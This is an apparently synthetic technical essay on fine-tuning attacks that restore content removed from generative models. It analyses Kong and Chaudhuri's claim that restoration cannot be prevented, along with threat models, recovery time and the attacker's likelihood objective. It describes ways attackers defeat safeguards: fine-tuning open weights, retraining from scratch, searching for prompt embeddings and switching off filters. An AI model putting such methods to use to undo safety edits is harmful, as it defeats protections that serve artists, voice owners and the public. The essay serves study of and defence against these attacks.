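# Fine-tuning attacks that restore removed content in generative models: the impossibility argument and the attacker's objective

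## Removing content from a generative model, and the attacker who fine-tunes it back

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples in its training data. Developers often find that a trained model also produces content they do not want, such as pictures in a living artist's style or speech in a celebrity's voice. They can edit the model so that it stops, but someone who has the edited model and some examples of the removed content can train the model further until it produces that content again. This is called a fine-tuning attack.

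The *learner* trains, edits and releases the model, and is therefore the defender. The *attacker* trains the released model further to bring back removed content, a result called *restoration*. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) wrote in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* that they believe a learner can do nothing to prevent restoration.

### Models as probability distributions

A generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs and generates an output by sampling from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image model, a network $G$ turns a vector of Gaussian noise $z$ into an output $x = G(z)$. Diffusion models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, also start with noise but remove it in many small steps. Language models generate text by sampling one fragment at a time.

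The *target set* $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of outputs that the learner does not want. The *probability mass* of a set is the chance that one sample from the model falls in it. *Removal* is any change to the trained model meant to stop it producing outputs in $\mathcal{X}$, by pushing the mass of $\mathcal{X}$ towards zero. The attacker wants to raise that mass again.

Most current models are conditional. The user supplies a condition $c$, such as a written prompt, a class label or a voice recording, and the model samples from the distribution $p_G(\cdot \mid c)$. A model of handwritten digits with ten labels has ten such distributions, while a text-to-image model has one for each possible prompt, all produced by the same network. Most of those prompts never occurred in training, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

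This makes removal harder to specify, because a learner cannot go through infinitely many prompts one at a time, and an unwanted output may be reachable from a prompt that nobody thought to list. Kong and Chaudhuri edit the model's response to a given set of bad prompts. They acknowledge that a prompt outside that set, such as "a day in the park", might still produce a violent picture with very low probability.

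### Training and fine-tuning

The network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. Training chooses them so as to make a loss small on average over the $N$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta; x_i).$$

For a generative model, a low loss means roughly that the model makes the training examples probable. Large networks only ever reach an approximate minimum, by repeating a small update many times:

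$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from already trained weights, on a new and usually small dataset. It takes little compute because the starting weights already contain most of what the model can do. Kong and Chaudhuri edited a text-to-image model in about half an hour on one graphics card, while training it takes more than a day. Their edit to a speech model took less than four hours on one card, while the original training took two to three days on eight. They made both edits by further training one part of the network. The attacker uses fine-tuning to restore the removed content, which also takes little compute.

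### Why learners edit the weights

The obvious way to prevent bad outputs is to remove the bad examples from the training data and retrain the model. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). It only partly worked, since on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from the retrained model, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

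A filter, which needs far fewer resources, is a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs and blocks the bad ones. It works as long as the learner runs it, but people who run the model on their own machines decide whether to use the filter. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, and users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still think filters are worth shipping with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, but call the filters trivial to disable.

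Learners therefore edit the weights, since nobody can run the model without them. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is reasonable for a user who runs the weights unchanged, but it does not hold for one who changes them. In the same year, Kong and Chaudhuri cited experiments in which fine-tuning on inappropriate images broke many such methods.

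### Redaction, unlearning and concept erasure

Three research areas work on removal, and they do not aim at quite the same thing.

**Redaction** concerns outputs. The edited model should not produce anything in $\mathcal{X}$, whether or not anything in $\mathcal{X}$ was in the training data. In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) defined the goal as a model of the data distribution restricted to everything outside the target set. Some of the content they wanted to remove, such as blurred pictures or unnatural sounds, is introduced by the network and has no source in the data. In the 2023 paper's example for a conditional model, a redacted model asked for a black bird with a white belly should draw one with a black belly instead.

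**Unlearning** aims to make an edited model resemble one that never saw certain training examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the research interest to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, under which a person can ask a company to delete their data. The company divides its training data into a *forget set* and a *retain set*, and the usual standard of success is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. For example, to remove someone's phone number, the company deletes every training document that contains it and retrains the model, or approximates the result of retraining.

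Even perfect unlearning need not achieve redaction. A model retrained without a particular phone number was still trained on many others, and could generate the deleted one. Kong and Chaudhuri's 2022 paper gives a simpler example, with numbers in place of images. The data come from a standard Gaussian, the learner fits a Gaussian to them, and the target set is everything at least 1.5 away from zero. The learner then deletes all the samples in the target set and fits again. The new Gaussian is narrower, but its tails still extend into the target set. With a large sample, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.55, and the mass on the target set, which would be zero in a redacted model, falls from about 13% to about 4%.

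Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that unlearning should be judged by a model's outputs. They prompted an image model whose makers had collected only openly licensed training pictures, and got recognisable images of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Proof that the model was not trained on the character would be of little use to a copyright owner. They propose certifying the rate of acceptable outputs on the retained material and the rate of unacceptable outputs on the forgotten material. But such a certificate covers only the model as the learner delivered it, so it no longer applies once an attacker has changed the weights.

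**Concept erasure** is the version of this work that deals with text-to-image models, and its target is an idea that the model picked up from a large and unknown part of its data. The stock example is Van Gogh. After erasure, a prompt that asks for a painting in his style gives a painting in some other style. Gandikota and colleagues do this with no images, only the name of the concept. If $P_{\theta^*}$ is the original model, they train the new one towards

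$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that image $x$ shows concept $c$, and $\eta$ (here a strength, not a step size) says how hard to push. With $\eta = 1$, an image that is 90% likely to be a Van Gogh becomes 90 times rarer relative to one that is 1% likely. The choice of layers to edit matters as well. Editing only the layers that read the prompt takes the style away mostly when the prompt names Van Gogh, while editing the others also strips traces of it from the work of other artists.

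Researchers use the word "removal" loosely. Bogen and colleagues reserve it for removing the influence of training data and call everything else "suppression". They point out that most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression. Suppressed information can remain in the weights, and further training may recover it.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker has, what they can do, and what counts as success. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), on defences for language models, assumes a strong attacker who has the weights and chooses the data, the loss, the update rule and the number of updates. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also allows the attacker to alter the weights before training starts. The learner knows none of these choices in advance and has to guess them.

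The learner also moves first, and only once. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively sycophantic, it went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues use these two cases to show what a learner gives up by releasing a model's weights.

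Not every attacker has this much control:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who holds the weights | Who runs the updates | What the learner can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts to a hosted model | Learner | Nobody | Filter, monitor, patch or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Learner | Learner, on the attacker's data | All of that, and also control the training |
| Partly protected release | Attacker, except for a small part | Attacker, on the exposed part | Rely on the protected part |
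| Open weights | Attacker | Attacker | Nothing, for copies already taken |

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers releases in which the provider publishes most of the weights and protects a small, safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The paper excludes attackers who delete or replace that part, on the ground that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and its argument depends heavily on that exclusion.

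The attacker needs examples of the target set, which are scarce for some targets. Assumptions about computing power vary. *Gradient Immunity* considers an attacker with a single graphics processor and about a hundred harmful examples. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) measures attackers by their training budget in general. It excludes those with the resources to train a language model from scratch, since no edit to a released model can stop someone who doesn't need it. The resources needed to train from scratch are thus a natural ceiling for any defence, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a family of methods that aim to bring the resources needed for restoration closer to that ceiling.

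*Success.* Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define *recovery time* as the number of updates before the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the released model and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack, meaning a particular choice of trainable weights, update rule and step sizes. If the loss never falls to the threshold, the recovery time is infinite. Recovery time depends on $\mathcal{A}$, so a long recovery time against one attack does not rule out a short one against another. It also depends on the threshold, which the defender sets in *Representation Noising* (2024). Li and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the edited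 model, after the attack, does about as well on the harmful task as the unedited model does after the same attack. This test is more informative because it shows how much the edit contributed.

The attacker wants a model that works. In *A Few Steps Further*, an attack counts as failed if the resulting model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency, so a defence can also succeed by making the attacker's fine-tuning ruin the model. The learner must keep the model useful too. Li and colleagues require that the released model stay good at its ordinary tasks and that honest users be able to fine-tune it for their own purposes. Without these conditions, the learner could meet any safety standard by releasing a model with random weights.

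### Prompts are a different problem

An attacker who only writes prompts doesn't change the weights and looks for a condition $c$ under which the edited model still puts mass on $\mathcal{X}$. Kong and Chaudhuri tested their bird model against an automated search for such prompts. The search succeeded for 36% to 66% of the redacted prompts, depending on the words removed, compared with 81% to 97% for an older editing method. To count as a success, an image only had to match the forbidden caption better than the replacement caption, as judged by a pair of trained encoders.

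Those figures measure how well the edit covers the space of prompts. They don't measure resistance to fine-tuning, which changes the model's output distributions, so a prompt that was harmless at release can produce the removed content afterwards. This could happen after a short period of training, even if the model had resisted every prompt anyone had tried.

Kong and Chaudhuri say that the learner cannot prevent restoration if the attacker has a dataset of the unwanted content. Casper and colleagues also say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, but they think learners can hope to make it onerous. A third view is that prevention works only if the model never learned the content, so that the attacker has to teach it from scratch. A fourth is that prevention works only if the learner withholds the weights, because an attacker without them cannot run an update that the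 learner does not control.

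## The case that no defence can prevent restoration

Most of Kong and Chaudhuri's 2023 paper is about how to redact a conditional model with little computation. Their claim about restoration takes up a few lines of the conclusion, just after they prove a short theorem on a related question. They do not prove the claim, and it does not follow from the theorem.

### Redaction by substitution

Many conditional models have two parts. A conditioning network $H$ turns the condition $c$ into a list of numbers $H(c)$, and a larger main network turns those numbers and some noise into an output. Kong and Chaudhuri retrain only the conditioning network. For every condition they want to redact, they choose a harmless reference condition $\hat c$ and aim for a new network $H'$ with

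$$H'(c) = \begin{cases} H(\hat c) & \text{if } c \text{ is on the redaction list,}\\ H(c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The main network then receives the numbers it would have received for the harmless request, and produces a harmless output.

For a simple model of handwritten digits, the learner can do this exactly. The conditioning network is a matrix with one column per digit, so if the learner copies the column for 9 over the column for 0, the model draws a 9 whenever a user asks for a 0. Text and speech models have more complicated conditioning networks, for which no such formula exists, so Kong and Chaudhuri train $H'$ to make the two sides of the equation as close as possible. In one experiment with their bird model, the reference for any prompt containing "blue" was the same prompt with "red" instead. Their speech model was trained on recordings of one woman but could also produce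 other voices. They redacted five of these other voices by mapping them onto the woman's voice, using four to six minutes of speech for each redacted voice.

The edits worked only partly. Between 65% and 81% of the images from redacted bird prompts were closer to the original model's image for the reference prompt than to its image for the redacted prompt. After the speech edits, a classifier still recognised the redacted voice in 0% to 16% of clips for the four female speakers and in 29% to 52% for the one male speaker, depending on the configuration.

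The edit leaves the main network unchanged, so the network can still draw a blue bird if it receives the right numbers. An attacker only has to repair the step that translates the prompt into those numbers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps, and that a little further training revives them. Kong and Chaudhuri's edit is such a wrapper by design. Kong and Chaudhuri also point out that someone with the weights edited by Gandikota and colleagues' concept erasure method might recover the original predictions by algebra, without any training.

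### What Proposition 1 proves

Kong and Chaudhuri consider whether a learner can redact content completely, so that the target set has probability exactly zero. They prove that this is impossible for one kind of deep generative model and argue that it may be impossible for most.

A *normalizing flow* is a generative model that turns $d$-dimensional Gaussian noise into $d$-dimensional data through an invertible function $F$. Its outputs have the distribution $F_\#\mathcal{N}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the standard Gaussian distribution. Proposition 1 states that if $F$ is invertible and smooth, every set $\mathcal{X}$ with non-zero volume has positive probability under $F_\#\mathcal{N}$.

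The proof takes three steps. An output lands in $\mathcal{X}$ exactly when the noise that produced it came from $F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})$, the set of all noise vectors that $F$ sends into $\mathcal{X}$. The two sets therefore have the same mass:

$$(F_\#\mathcal{N})(\mathcal{X}) = \int_{F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})} \mathcal{N}(z)\,dz = \mathcal{N}(F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})).$$

Next, $F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})$ must have non-zero volume. Kong and Chaudhuri assert this without an argument, but it follows from the standard fact that a smooth function cannot map a set of zero volume onto a set of non-zero volume in the same space. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks (2020)* proves this for functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and any smooth function behaves like that on a small enough region. Since $F$ maps $F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})$ onto $\mathcal{X}$, which has non-zero volume,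 $F^{-1}(\mathcal{X})$ must too. Finally, the Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so its integral over a set of non-zero volume is positive.

The simplest possible flow is $x = \sigma z$ in one dimension. If the target set is again everything at least 1.5 away from zero, its mass falls from about 13% with $\sigma = 1$ to 0.3% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and about $7 \times 10^{-51}$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. The learner can make the mass as small as they like, with increasing harm to the model's other outputs, but no positive $\sigma$ makes it zero.

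### How far the proposition reaches

Content can have positive probability and still be so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. A standard Gaussian puts about $4 \times 10^{-350}$ of its mass beyond 40. Drawing a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would give a chance of about $10^{-323}$ of seeing one such value. A real computer would never return one, because its finite precision limits the largest value it can sample. Reducing the target set's mass to $10^{-350}$ would therefore be a satisfactory result for a learner. The redacted speech model, by contrast, still produced the man's voice in at least 29% of clips.

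The proposition also holds for every smooth, invertible $F$, including the original model, the redacted one, and an untrained one with random weights. It therefore gives no way to tell a good redaction from a bad one. It does not apply to fine-tuning either, because $F$ stays fixed throughout the proof.

Other kinds of model need their own argument. A language model gives every fragment of text some positive probability at each step, so every possible text has positive probability unless the software discards unlikely fragments when it samples. The same conclusion can be false for many image models. A GAN usually makes an image of many thousands of numbers from a noise vector of about a hundred. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks (2017)* proves that the outputs of an ordinary generator network lie on a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions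 than the noise. These surfaces have zero volume in the space of all images, much as a line has zero area, and they can miss a target set entirely. This result depends on the generator being smooth. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training (2017)* uses space-filling curves, which are not differentiable, to show that a generator can cover the whole output space from fewer dimensions.

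This limitation applies to Kong and Chaudhuri's own text-to-image model, which is a GAN. It also applies to Stable Diffusion, which uses a fixed decoder to compute the 786,432 numbers in each 512-by-512 picture from 16,384 numbers.

A toy generator shows how little this matters to an attacker. Let the outputs be points in the plane, and let

$$G_a(z) = (z, a),$$

where $z$ is a single Gaussian number and $a$ is the model's only weight. All outputs lie on a horizontal line at height $a$. Let the target set be a disc of radius 1 centred at $(0, 5)$. If the learner releases the model with $a = 0$, the line misses the disc and the target set has a mass of exactly zero, so the redaction is perfect. An attacker who changes $a$ to 5 gets an output inside the disc 68% of the time. So a learner can achieve what Proposition 1 rules out for flows and still have no protection against someone who edits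 the weights.

### The conjecture and its citation

Kong and Chaudhuri introduce the claim about fine-tuning straight after the proof, with the words "We believe there is an impossibility result". If an adversary fine-tunes on a dataset of inappropriate samples, they write, "there is nothing a learner can do to prevent this". For a normalizing flow, they say that the attacker could maximise the average log-probability of the removed examples, and that the target set would gain mass as a result. They do not prove that this optimisation succeeds from every starting point, and they do not define what a learner may do or how much training the attacker may use. In the next paragraph they refer to "this impossibility result" as though they had established it, but it is still a conjecture.

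The wording also allows two readings. The weaker one is that for every release $\theta$ there is some attack $\mathcal{A}$ with a finite recovery time $\tau^\epsilon(\theta; \mathcal{A})$, as defined earlier. The stronger one is that some such attack also needs only a modest dataset and far less computing than training a new model. Only the stronger reading would make it pointless for a learner to try to increase the data and computing an attack needs.

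As evidence, Kong and Chaudhuri cite *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and Hegde, 2023), which they say showed that fine-tuning on inappropriate samples breaks many methods. However, Pham and colleagues left the weights of every erased model unchanged and searched for a new input vector, a kind of artificial word, that would make the model produce the erased concept. Their experiments therefore did not test the claim about fine-tuning.

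The search worked well. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of the original model's images, 0.3% after erasure, and 59.7% when the prompt contained the artificial word. Erasing nudity cut the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 798 to an average of 240 across the methods, and the artificial word raised it to 2,193.

These results give the conjecture some indirect support. An attacker who can change the weights can do everything an attacker with frozen weights can, so the five methods Pham and colleagues tested would be no safer against fine-tuning. But two of the five leave the weights alone and only change how the model samples. All five date from the first half of 2023 or earlier, and their makers designed them to stop a model responding to prompts, without training it to resist later fine-tuning. Their failure is therefore weak evidence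 against a defence built to resist fine-tuning.

Kong and Chaudhuri still think redaction is worth doing. They write that their method has "largely increased the barrier" to generating unwanted content, and give the example of an attacker who has too few recordings of a celebrity's voice to undo the redaction by fine-tuning. This is consistent with the conjecture, which assumes that the attacker has the data. After redaction, a user needs a dataset and some training as well as the right input.

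How much protection this gives depends on the target. A private person with no public recordings would be better protected than a celebrity, since many celebrities have hours of speech in public recordings. Kong and Chaudhuri needed only four to six minutes of a voice to redact it. Restoring one may take more or less data, and later work measured how much attackers need. Kong and Chaudhuri also recommend combining several security mechanisms.

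### The overwriting argument

The following argument for the conjecture is a reconstruction that Kong and Chaudhuri do not make, but it is better than the one in the paper. An attacker who has downloaded a model can replace all of its weights with random values and train it from the beginning on data that includes the target content. Whatever the learner did to the released weights is then irrelevant.

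Let $C(\theta)$ be the lowest cost at which any attack turns the release $\theta$ into a useful model that produces the target set, and let $C_0$ be the cost of building such a model from nothing. Then

$$C(\theta) \le C_0 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

This proves the weaker reading of the conjecture for any attacker who can pay $C_0$. It also shows that the ceiling on defences, which earlier sources had assumed, follows from the attacker holding the weights. A defence can raise the attacker's cost to at most $C_0$. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) aimed for this ceiling by trying to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". The paper distinguished the cost of data from the cost of computing, and an attacker may be short of only one.

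The ceiling varies widely between models. Kong and Chaudhuri's text-to-image model takes days to train on one or more graphics cards, so even a perfect defence would delay an attacker by only days. But few people could afford to repeat Stable Diffusion 2.0's training. $C_0$ also includes the cost of general ability, because the attacker described in *A Few Steps Further* has failed if the restored model is no good at anything else.

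In practice the ceiling is often lower than $C_0$. Henderson and colleagues point out that the attacker can start from a comparable model without the defence if one is publicly available. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) face the same problem in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, where their defence stops image models from editing protected pictures. They have to assume that the attacker cannot get the original weights of the parts they modified, because an attacker could use those weights to restore the model without any training.

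The attacker can also train a new model on the released model's outputs, which must be good for ordinary requests if the released model is to be useful. Kang and colleagues exclude this attack from their tests because "no weight-level defense can withstand it in principle". Their defence lengthened the attack they did test from one pass through the attacker's data to more than twenty, and they call the improvement "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

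Attacks also tend to become cheaper over time, because computing gets cheaper while the released weights stay the same. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs (2024)* proposes a defence for language models and acknowledges that attackers can eventually get around it. A successful attacker can also publish the restored weights, so that others can download them without repeating the attack.

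### Four gaps

The overwriting argument applies to attackers who have the resources to retrain the model from scratch. Kong and Chaudhuri had in mind an attack that needs fewer resources, in which someone fine-tunes the released model on a set of unwanted examples. The stronger reading, that no defence can prevent this attack either, requires evidence that suitable weights exist, that training reaches them, that it does so with few resources, and that the resulting model can do more than reproduce the attacker's own examples.

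The easiest of these to show is existence, meaning that some setting of the weights produces the content. If the learner edited a model that used to produce the content, the original weights are a solution, provided that the edited network can still represent the original function. If the model was never trained on the content, there is no earlier version to supply those weights. A network of the same size could probably still represent the content, but this would have to be shown.

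Even where good weights exist, gradient descent may not find them. Suppose the attacker of the toy generator $G_a$ tries to increase the mass of the disc directly, starting from $a = 0$. Moving the line slightly up or down leaves the mass at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't move the line. If the attacker instead minimises half the average squared difference between $a$ and the heights of their examples, which average 5, the gradient is $a - 5$ and every update moves the line towards the disc. The attacker chooses the loss after seeing the weights and can try another if the first fails, so a learner who relies on attacks stalling would need weights from which all of them stall.

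The number of updates an attack needs depends on details that do not show in the model's outputs. With a step size of 0.1, the second attack moves the line into the disc after 16 updates. If the learner instead stores the weight in different units, as $a = kb$, and releases $b = 0$, the model's outputs are exactly the same, but each update to $b$ moves $a$ by $k^2$ times as much. With $k^2 = 10$ the attack succeeds after one update, and with $k^2 = 0.01$ it takes 1,609. The attacker could cancel the slowdown by taking larger steps or changing the units back.

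Rosati and colleagues prove in general that a learner can rescale a network's weights in a way that changes how gradient descent proceeds but not what the network computes. They also construct a model that gives the same output for every input, and so reveals nothing about the target, but recovers in a single update because its internal features are intact and only the final weights that read them are zero. How much a model reveals about the content at release therefore does not determine how much fine-tuning is needed to restore it.

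The remaining gap in the argument is that a successful attack may give the attacker nothing new. Fine-tuning trains the model to make the attacker's examples more probable, which it can do by memorising them. The probability mass of the target set would then go up, as Kong and Chaudhuri predict, but the model would only return copies of pictures or recordings that the attacker already has. An attacker who fine-tunes on thirty paintings wants new ones, and whether they get them depends on how much the model has already learned about painting and how well the thirty examples represent the rest of the target set.

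## What the attacker optimises and how it moves probability

In the attack that Kong and Chaudhuri describe for a normalizing flow, the attacker changes the function $F$ to maximise the *log-likelihood*, the average log-probability of examples from the target set:

$$\arg\max_F \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}} \log p(x), \qquad p = F_\#\mathcal{N}.$$

They use only a standard result to turn this into a formula the attacker can compute. They also claim, without proof, that the target set then gains probability mass. That claim is harder to justify and has exceptions.

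### Deriving the objective

Because $F$ is invertible, each output $x$ comes from exactly one noise vector, $z = F^{-1}(x)$. Take a small region around $z$. The function maps it onto a small region around $x$ with the same mass, as in the proof of Proposition 1. The volumes of the two regions differ by the factor $|\det \nabla F(z)|$, where $\nabla F(z)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $z$. Density is mass divided by volume, so

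$$p(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z)}{|\det \nabla F(z)|}.$$

If $F$ doubles the volume of the region, the density halves. This is the change-of-variables formula, which *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019) explains in the same way.

The Gaussian density in $d$ dimensions is $\mathcal{N}(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

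$$\log p(x) = -\frac{\|z\|^2}{2} - \log|\det \nabla F(z)| - \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last term does not depend on $F$, so the attacker can ignore it. Maximising what remains is the same as minimising its negative:

$$\arg\min_F \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\left[\frac{\|z\|^2}{2} + \log|\det \nabla F(z)|\right], \qquad z = F^{-1}(x).$$

The first term is small when the examples come from noise near the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest. The second is small when $F$ compresses the space around the examples, so that a lot of noise lands close to them.

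Neither term would work alone. If $F$ stretches space enormously, every example's noise vector is close to zero, but the outputs are so spread out that hardly any land near an example. If $F$ squeezes all the noise into a tiny region, the second term becomes very negative, but any example outside that region has a noise vector far from the origin, which the first term penalises.

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains an image model with the same loss, written in terms of the inverse $f = F^{-1}$. The second term becomes $-\log|\det \nabla f(x)|$. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues say this term prevents collapse because it makes the model send similar images to well-separated noise vectors.

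Kong and Chaudhuri write the final average over $z$ instead of $x$, which can mislead. The examples stay fixed while $F$ changes, so their noise vectors move. If the attacker held the noise vectors fixed, the first term would be constant and the optimisation would only compress.

The learner's edit does not appear in the formula, so the best $F$ is the same whatever weights the learner released, as long as the network can still represent the same functions. The edit affects only where the attacker's optimisation starts and how fast it proceeds.

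### Which examples?

The notation $x \sim \mathcal{X}$ uses a set where a distribution is needed. A set of pictures does not determine how often each picture should be sampled, so the objective needs a distribution $q$ that puts all its mass in $\mathcal{X}$. Two natural choices are the distribution of such pictures in the world and the original model's distribution restricted to $\mathcal{X}$. In practice the attacker has a finite list of examples from $q$ and no formula for it. Two attackers with the same target set can have different objectives, for example if one has paintings from an artist's whole career and the other has only paintings from the last year of that career.

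Once there is a $q$, the objective splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q \log p(x) = h(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The entropy $h(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q \log q(x)$ measures how spread out the examples are and does not depend on $F$. The *KL divergence* measures how far the model is from $q$ and is zero only if they agree. Maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising the KL divergence.

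The order of the two distributions matters. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) points out that this order penalises a model for having almost no density where $q$ has some. This pushes the model to cover everything $q$ covers.

### A floor under the mass

Write $p(\mathcal{X})$ for the model's mass on the target set. If $q$ has all its mass in $\mathcal{X}$, then

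$$p(\mathcal{X}) \ge e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}.$$

To prove this, integrate $p$ over the part of $\mathcal{X}$ where $q$ is positive. This can only leave mass out, and multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average:

$$p(\mathcal{X}) \ge \int_{q>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Hence

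$$\log p(\mathcal{X}) \ge \mathbb{E}_q \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

and taking exponentials gives the result.

We can also see this by recording only whether a sample lies in $\mathcal{X}$. Discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the record's distributions under $q$ and under the model is at most the original divergence. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) proves this inequality and uses it for a different purpose. A sample from $q$ always lies in $\mathcal{X}$, and a sample from the model does with probability $p(\mathcal{X})$, so the divergence between these two distributions of the record is exactly $-\log p(\mathcal{X})$.

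The bound is exact when $q$ is the model's own distribution restricted to $\mathcal{X}$. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) proves this for finite sets, and the general case works the same way, because $p/q$ is constant on $\mathcal{X}$ and Jensen's inequality holds with equality. The more the relative probabilities that $q$ assigns within $\mathcal{X}$ differ from the model's, the further the true mass can be above the lower bound.

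A few stray examples do not destroy the guarantee. If only a fraction $q(\mathcal{X})$ of the attacker's examples lie in the target set, an inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives

$$p(\mathcal{X}) \ge \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln 2}{q(\mathcal{X})}\right).$$

With a KL divergence of 0.5, the floor is 0.61 if every example is in $\mathcal{X}$, and this weaker formula gives a floor of 0.27 if a tenth of the examples are outside $\mathcal{X}$.

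So an attacker who raises the average of $\log p$ over $q$ raises a lower bound on the mass. The mass may still fall if it started well above that bound.

### A worked example

Let the flow be $F(z) = \mu + \sigma z$ in one dimension, with $\sigma > 0$, let the target set be the interval $[4, 5]$, and let $q$ be uniform on it. Then $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$ and $\nabla F = \sigma$. The average squared distance of the examples from $\mu$ is $(4.5 - \mu)^2 + 1/12$, where $1/12$ is the variance of $q$. The attacker minimises

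$$\frac{(4.5 - \mu)^2 + 1/12}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma.$$

The best $\mu$ is 4.5 for any $\sigma$. With $\mu = 4.5$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = 1/12$, or $\sigma \approx 0.289$. The optimal model has the same mean and variance as the examples.

An interval of length 1 has $h(q) = 0$, so the average log-likelihood is minus the KL divergence, and the floor is the exponential of that average.

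| Model | Average log-likelihood | Floor | Mass on $[4,5]$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released: $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ | −11.09 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Best $\sigma$ with $\mu$ still 0: $\sigma \approx 4.51$ | −2.93 | 0.0537 | 0.0538 |
| Optimum: $\mu = 4.5$, $\sigma \approx 0.289$ | −0.18 | 0.838 | 0.917 |
| Too narrow: $\mu = 4.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | −2.78 | 0.062 | 0.9999994 |

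The attack raises the probability of the removed content from about 1 in 32,000 to 92%. This probability must start to rise early in the attack. The released model has a KL divergence of 11.09, and once the attacker reduces that below 10.37, the lower bound on the probability exceeds its original value.

In the second row, the attacker has only widened the Gaussian. Its density is almost flat between 4 and 5, as $q$ is, and the floor is almost exact.

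The last row shows that higher likelihood does not always mean more mass on the target set. If an attacker started from this narrow model and maximised the likelihood, $\sigma$ would grow from 0.1 to 0.289 and the mass would fall from almost 1 to 0.917. An attacker who cared only about mass would shrink $\sigma$ towards zero and get a model that always returns 4.5. The likelihood penalises such a model because it gives very little density to the examples near 4 and 5. The likelihood is therefore a better objective than the mass for an attacker who wants varied outputs.

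At the optimum, 8% of the outputs still miss the interval, because a Gaussian has tails and $q$ does not. A more flexible flow could bring the share inside the interval as close to 100% as the attacker likes, since Papamakarios and colleagues show that an invertible, differentiable $F$ can produce any density that is positive everywhere and reasonably smooth. The attacker could not reach 100%, for the same reason that the learner cannot reach zero. By Proposition 1, everything outside $[4, 5]$ keeps some mass too.

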